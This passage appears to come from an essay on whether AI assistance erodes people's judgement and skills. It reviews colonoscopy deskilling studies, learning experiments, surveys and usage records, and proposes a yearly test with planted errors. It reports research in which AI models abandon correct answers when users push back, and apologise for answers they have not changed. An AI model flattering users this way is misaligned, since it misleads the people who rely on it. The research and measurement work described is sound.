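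With either method, a patient who can't tell whether a chatbot is right about two drugs may also be unable to tell whether a critic is right about the chatbot. If so, she has moved her trust from one model to another, and both may make the same mistake. A critic helps her most when it points to something she can check herself, such as a line in the leaflet that the first answer left out. In some of Anthropic's debates, the judge could see verified quotations from the story, which serve the same purpose.

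### What developers say they want

The large developers say they want assistants that people can question. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has listed honesty and human agency among its main values since an update in October 2026. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on itself. An assistant can meet both aims and still disagree with its user. It can tell the tenant that it still thinks she owes two months' notice, explain why, and leave the decision to her.

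These documents describe what the companies intend, but measured behaviour varies a lot even between models from the same company. On the visual puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up 39% of its right answers and GPT-5.6 Luna 65%, while Claude Opus 5 gave up 38% and Claude Sonnet 5 68%. Jawaid and colleagues ran those tests in September 2026, so the results don't measure the effect of OpenAI's update. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra confirmed the student's correct work on 96.5% of the truss problems, but nobody has shown how much of that is due to a written rule and how much to greater ability.

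Frank disagreement also seems rare. Models openly pushed back in 2.3% of the replies that Alnasser and colleagues collected. An apology for an answer that the model hasn't changed is at best confusing, though a polite reply can still be honest.

### What users will put up with

Measures that make people check AI answers take time, and people often dislike them. In Buçinca's experiment, the prompts that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating. Suppose a 30-second prompt appears with each of 1,000 answers, 10 of which are wrong. The user spends more than eight hours on prompts. If this helps them catch two extra errors, they have spent over four hours per error, which is too long for recipes and train times. If the prompt appeared only with the 50 answers about medicines or money, it would take 25 minutes, and the errors it caught would probably matter more.

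Users' ratings are a poor way to choose between such designs. Ghosh's participants rated the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but those who used it overlooked more errors.

Training on users' choices creates the same problem. An assistant that admits doubt or stands by an unwelcome answer may lose votes to one that does neither, as the earlier examples of confident falsehoods and the GPT-4o update suggest. Training on those votes could remove both behaviours, which make it useful to question an assistant.

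Developers could instead test a design by what people do with it. They could give people a mix of correct answers and answers with known errors, then measure how many errors people catch, how many correct answers they reject and how long they take. Such a test might show that a prompt people find mildly annoying works well, or that one they like makes no difference.

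## Measuring whether confidence and judgement are eroding

A test that mixes correct answers with known errors shows how well people judge AI answers now. Researchers would have to test the same people again a year or two later to find out whether their judgement is getting worse. Li Gan and Eric Gan point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) that nobody has yet measured how the ability to detect errors changes over the long run. The existing evidence comes from shorter studies, opinion surveys and usage records.

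### What would count as erosion

Judgement is eroding if the same people catch a smaller share of comparable errors than they used to, or keep more of their doubts to themselves, while the AI's answers stay equally good. If the answers have improved, that could explain either change.

An hour-long experiment can show that people do worse straight after using AI, but not whether the effect lasts until the next morning or builds up over years. In opinion surveys, people who have stopped noticing errors may honestly report that their judgement is as good as ever, because they don't know how many they miss.

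People can also fail to gain a skill. If a radiologist reads scans less well after ten years with AI, testing her every year would reveal it. But a trainee who has always had AI has no pre-AI results of his own, so researchers would have to compare him with earlier trainees at the same stage.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when working without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures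 in the three months after.

A fall of six percentage points on those numbers is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises several published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection rates. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. If the centres tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would have dropped even if the doctors had lost no skill.

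A Norwegian trial found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
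| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. But the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. By a rough conversion of its margins of error, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, or risen to about 31%. The inexperienced doctors performed their last procedures an average of about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

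The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline might have faded once the doctors stopped using AI altogether. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

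Although none of these doctors had to decide whether an AI's claim was true, a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will also notice fewer of the ones the AI misses.

### Experiments on learning and unaided work

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence, though mostly about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The group with AI was not significantly faster at the tasks.

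The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers most need to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. Within the AI group, four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the seven may have been more eager to learn.

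These programmers had never had the skill being tested, so they couldn't lose it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill most adults have learned, calculating with fractions. Some participants worked through 12 problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and others worked alone. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

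Part of that gap was probably an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, the researchers screened participants with a short test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could be due to chance.

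After fifteen minutes with a chatbot, people who had been copying answers probably still knew how to add fractions, but had practised less and felt less like working, especially as their pay did not depend on their score. Those who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. A habit of giving up quickly would also make people worse at checking AI answers. But this AI gave correct answers, so the experiment didn't test whether people would challenge a wrong one.

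Guidance may reduce the harm of practising with AI. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. The harm was smaller when the AI acted as a tutor that supported students' own work.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring erosion because it tested the same 67 people three times over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. Their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

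The whole decline came from fake items, while accuracy on real items stayed about the same. People therefore seem to have become worse at telling real from fake. If they had only become readier to believe the news, they should have got more of the real items right, unless they were already recognising nearly all of them.

But the loss may have been temporary. People's accuracy at the start of each session, measured before they talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. Tiredness or a brief habit of leaning on the chatbot would explain this pattern better than a permanent loss. The study also had no group that went without AI, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to say what caused the decline. People doing the same 40-minute task for the third time might have become careless anyway.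 They also got no practice in catching the chatbot's errors, because the researchers had already removed the six items it misjudged.

### How good results can hide a loss

People may not notice that they are losing a skill, because their work with AI stays good. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a study in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. In the last round, people who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The people who had asked for help did worse alone than their results with AI suggested. But they may have been weaker solvers from the start, since people chose whether to ask for help.

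Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, finds a similar problem in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limit on AI. Programmers who let AI do the work can produce the same results as those who learn from it. Supervised in-person contests that ban AI seem to admit the programmers who kept learning.

Even a careful organisation can lose skill this way. In a model by Gan and Gan, staff review work with the help of an automated checker, and their employer pays for only as much practice as seems worthwhile. With a weak checker, the staff catch 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first breaks down. With a very good one, they catch 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it breaks down, because practice no longer seemed worth paying for. These figures come from a simulation, and the staff recover most of the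 loss within ten periods because retraining starts at once. The result also assumes that a better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working, whereas some tools make it more useful.

Aviation provides some evidence that practice matters. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation retained their physical control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

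### What people say about their own judgement

Most evidence about confidence is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more.

This fits the idea that trust in AI makes people less careful, but other explanations fit too. An easy task might make someone trust the AI and give them little to think about. Self-confident people may simply rate their own thinking more highly. Self-reports can show when people believe they check and why they stop, but not how many errors they catch. A single survey also can't show a change. Repeating the May 2025 survey of how Americans check AI answers would at least show whether people say they check less.

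Focus groups give a fuller picture of what it is like to stop trusting one's own judgement. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. Their course encouraged them to use AI while building a web application in teams. Nearly half had never done web development, and the first deadlines were tight.

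When the moderator asked students what they did with AI output they couldn't assess, one said they would "try to keep going" and another said "Cross your fingers", while four more nodded. Some students produced code they did not understand, and when it broke, they asked the AI to fix it and understood even less. One felt ashamed to rely on AI instead of their own knowledge. Another said of their team, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did".

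That team may have been right about the AI on average, but they couldn't tell when it was wrong, so they could do little with their doubts. Even a student who held to the view, perhaps correctly, that a change was unnecessary kept reconsidering it because the AI insisted and seemed to know more.

Other students regained their judgement during the course. One team's project "failed spectacularly" before the first deadline. The team then spent three hours watching videos about the software framework they were using and concluded that the AI couldn't handle it without more guidance. Others had the AI work in small steps they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, or asked it to explain the code. Several said that lighter requirements or a lecture on using AI had helped. In these accounts, confidence returned along with knowledge, which suggests that just telling people to trust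 themselves would achieve little.

The focus groups can't show how common such experiences are. They included eight of the 16 teams, and the researchers left out teams with serious conflicts or members who had not contributed. Students were also looking back on a stressful project that some found pointless for other reasons. But a university that relied only on their answers to multiple-choice questions would have missed most of what they described. Almost all agreed that AI had saved time or helped them reach their goals, although 15 students after the first phase and 14 after the second disagreed that it had helped them learn software architecture.

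### What usage records can show

AI companies can observe people's behaviour directly, without relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported in 2026 that experienced users of its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code over many steps, automatically approve its actions more often than new users do, and also interrupt it more often.

Someone who lets the agent run and stops it when it goes wrong may be supervising it better than someone who has to approve each step, because the second person can click "yes" forty times without reading anything. Automatic approval is therefore not necessarily a sign of complacency. The extra interruptions by experienced users are consistent with this, but those users may also give the agent harder tasks, or interrupt it because they have changed their minds. New users who disliked the agent may have left, so the experienced group may never have been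 typical.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps for each of two users, and 20 of the steps are faulty. The new user interrupts 50 steps, 5 of them faulty. The experienced user interrupts 90. If 15 of those are faulty, the experienced user catches three times as many faults as the new user. If only 2 are, the experienced user catches fewer faults despite interrupting more. A count of interruptions would be the same in both cases, so experts would have to review a random sample of steps, including ones nobody interrupted, to find out which is true.

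Usage records also miss what people do elsewhere. A tenant who checks her lease and ignores a chatbot's answer leaves the same record as one who believes it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a more general gap: usage records cover huge numbers of people but show them using skills they already have, while experiments can show people learning but only on a small scale. The Arena study of votes on unchanged models partly avoided these problems by following the same voters over time, but it measured how people voted, not whether they caught factual errors.

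### Challenging professionals with AI's help

People may become more willing to challenge human experts even as they challenge AI less. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* (August 2026) reports that 64% of people feel confident challenging professional advice after checking it with AI. The figure was 70% for people aged 18 to 34 and 49% for those over 45. Just over half (53%) said they use AI to check what experts tell them before deciding whether to agree.

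The figures are weak evidence of a trend. They come from a survey of 15,428 adults by Use.AI, an AI company with an interest in people consulting AI. TechRadar doesn't explain how the company chose its respondents or exactly what it asked them. The article describes the 64% both as people who feel confident and as people who feel more confident than before. Only the second description implies a change, and it relies on people's memory of how they used to feel.

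Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that people have become more critical overall. A patient who rejects her doctor's advice because a chatbot disagrees has challenged the doctor but accepted the chatbot's answer, perhaps because she now trusts the chatbot more. A survey only about challenging professionals would count her as more confident, although she might be less willing than before to question the AI. Ihor Herasymov, Use.AI's chief executive, says that AI "has democratized confidence faster than it has democratised knowledge".

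A more useful survey would ask people to recall the last time a professional and a chatbot disagreed, and say which one they followed and whether they checked anywhere else. Knowing which one was right would also help, though many respondents won't have found out.

General surveys of trust in AI are also hard to interpret, because trust should rise as AI improves. Suppose an AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, while people's estimate of its accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. They trust it more but underrate it by 10 points instead of 5. Rising trust is a sign of trouble only if it outpaces accuracy on the subjects people ask about.

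### A yearly test with planted errors

A direct test of erosion could start with 1,000 ordinary chatbot users and 1,000 experts, such as nurses, tax advisers and programmers. Every year, each person would read 20 stored AI answers, half of them containing a planted error, and decide what to do about each one. They could use a search engine, as they would at home. Specialists would agree beforehand on which answers are right and what is wrong with the others. Because the stored answers would stay the same, the errors would not become subtler as AI improved. The researchers would rotate several matched sets so that nobody saw the same answer twice.

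They would also have to count how often people reject right answers. As Gan and Gan note, someone who rejected everything would otherwise appear to have perfect judgement. A standard measure that uses both rates is

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers flagged) − *z*(share of right answers flagged),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero and 84% at about one. A higher *d*′ means that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table uses invented results to show why this matters.

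| Group | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Third year, if people object less | 40% | 4% | 1.50 |
| Third year, if people judge less well | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |

The share of wrong answers that people flag falls from 60% to 40% in both third-year cases. If they also flag fewer right answers, they can still tell right from wrong about as well as before, but they need stronger evidence before they object. If they flag as many right answers as before, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

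People may object less because they feel fewer doubts or because they keep their doubts to themselves. To find out which, researchers could let participants accept, check, question or reject each answer, then ask how likely they had thought it was that the answer was wrong. Asking earlier might change what people do, as the confidence ratings in the film experiments apparently did. Researchers could also include a few answers that are correct but incomplete, to test whether people's standards have changed.

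Participants should know roughly how many of the answers are wrong. Otherwise, people used to a very accurate AI might reasonably object less than they did in the first year. Some participants should get sets in which only one answer in twenty is wrong, because real chatbots are wrong far less than half the time and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Measuring how often these participants catch errors would require more people or more answers.

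Ten wrong answers a year are too few to assess one person. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 wrong and 100 right answers would leave a standard error of about 0.25 in *d*′, half the drop in the table. But 1,000 people would make 10,000 judgements of wrong answers each year. If chance variation between judgements were the only source of error, that would be enough to measure a yearly change in the group's catch rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, and dropouts could distort the results. Rani and colleagues lost 28 of their 105 recruits in four weeks.

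Each year, the researchers could add errors made by current models to the stored set. If people caught as many of the old errors as before but fewer of the new ones, the new errors would be harder to catch. If they caught fewer of the old errors too, the people would have changed, because those errors stay the same from year to year.

Finding a change would not show that AI had caused it. For workplaces, Gan and Gan propose introducing an AI checking tool to teams in random order, so that researchers can compare teams that have it with teams still waiting for it. This would be impractical for the public, because most people can already use a chatbot, but researchers could ask a random half of the panel to avoid AI for a week before the test. If that half did better, at least part of the loss would be temporary, a question the colonoscopy studies could not settle. Researchers would have to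 check that people complied, because in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, a quarter to a third of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

The panel would also need new trainees every year. If each year's new nurses were worse at spotting a wrong dose than the previous year's, while qualified nurses stayed as good as ever, retesting the same people would show no decline.

Some industries already test people regularly on skills they seldom use. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must take an operating test every year and work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. A hospital or tax office that relies on AI could require its reviewers to check some cases without it.

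Regular testing gives an employer time to respond. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each year and new training takes four years to have any effect. By Gan and Gan's formula, reviewers would have to start 37% above the minimum to avoid falling below it before the training helps. An employer that tested them only after a serious mistake might find that they had been below the minimum for years.
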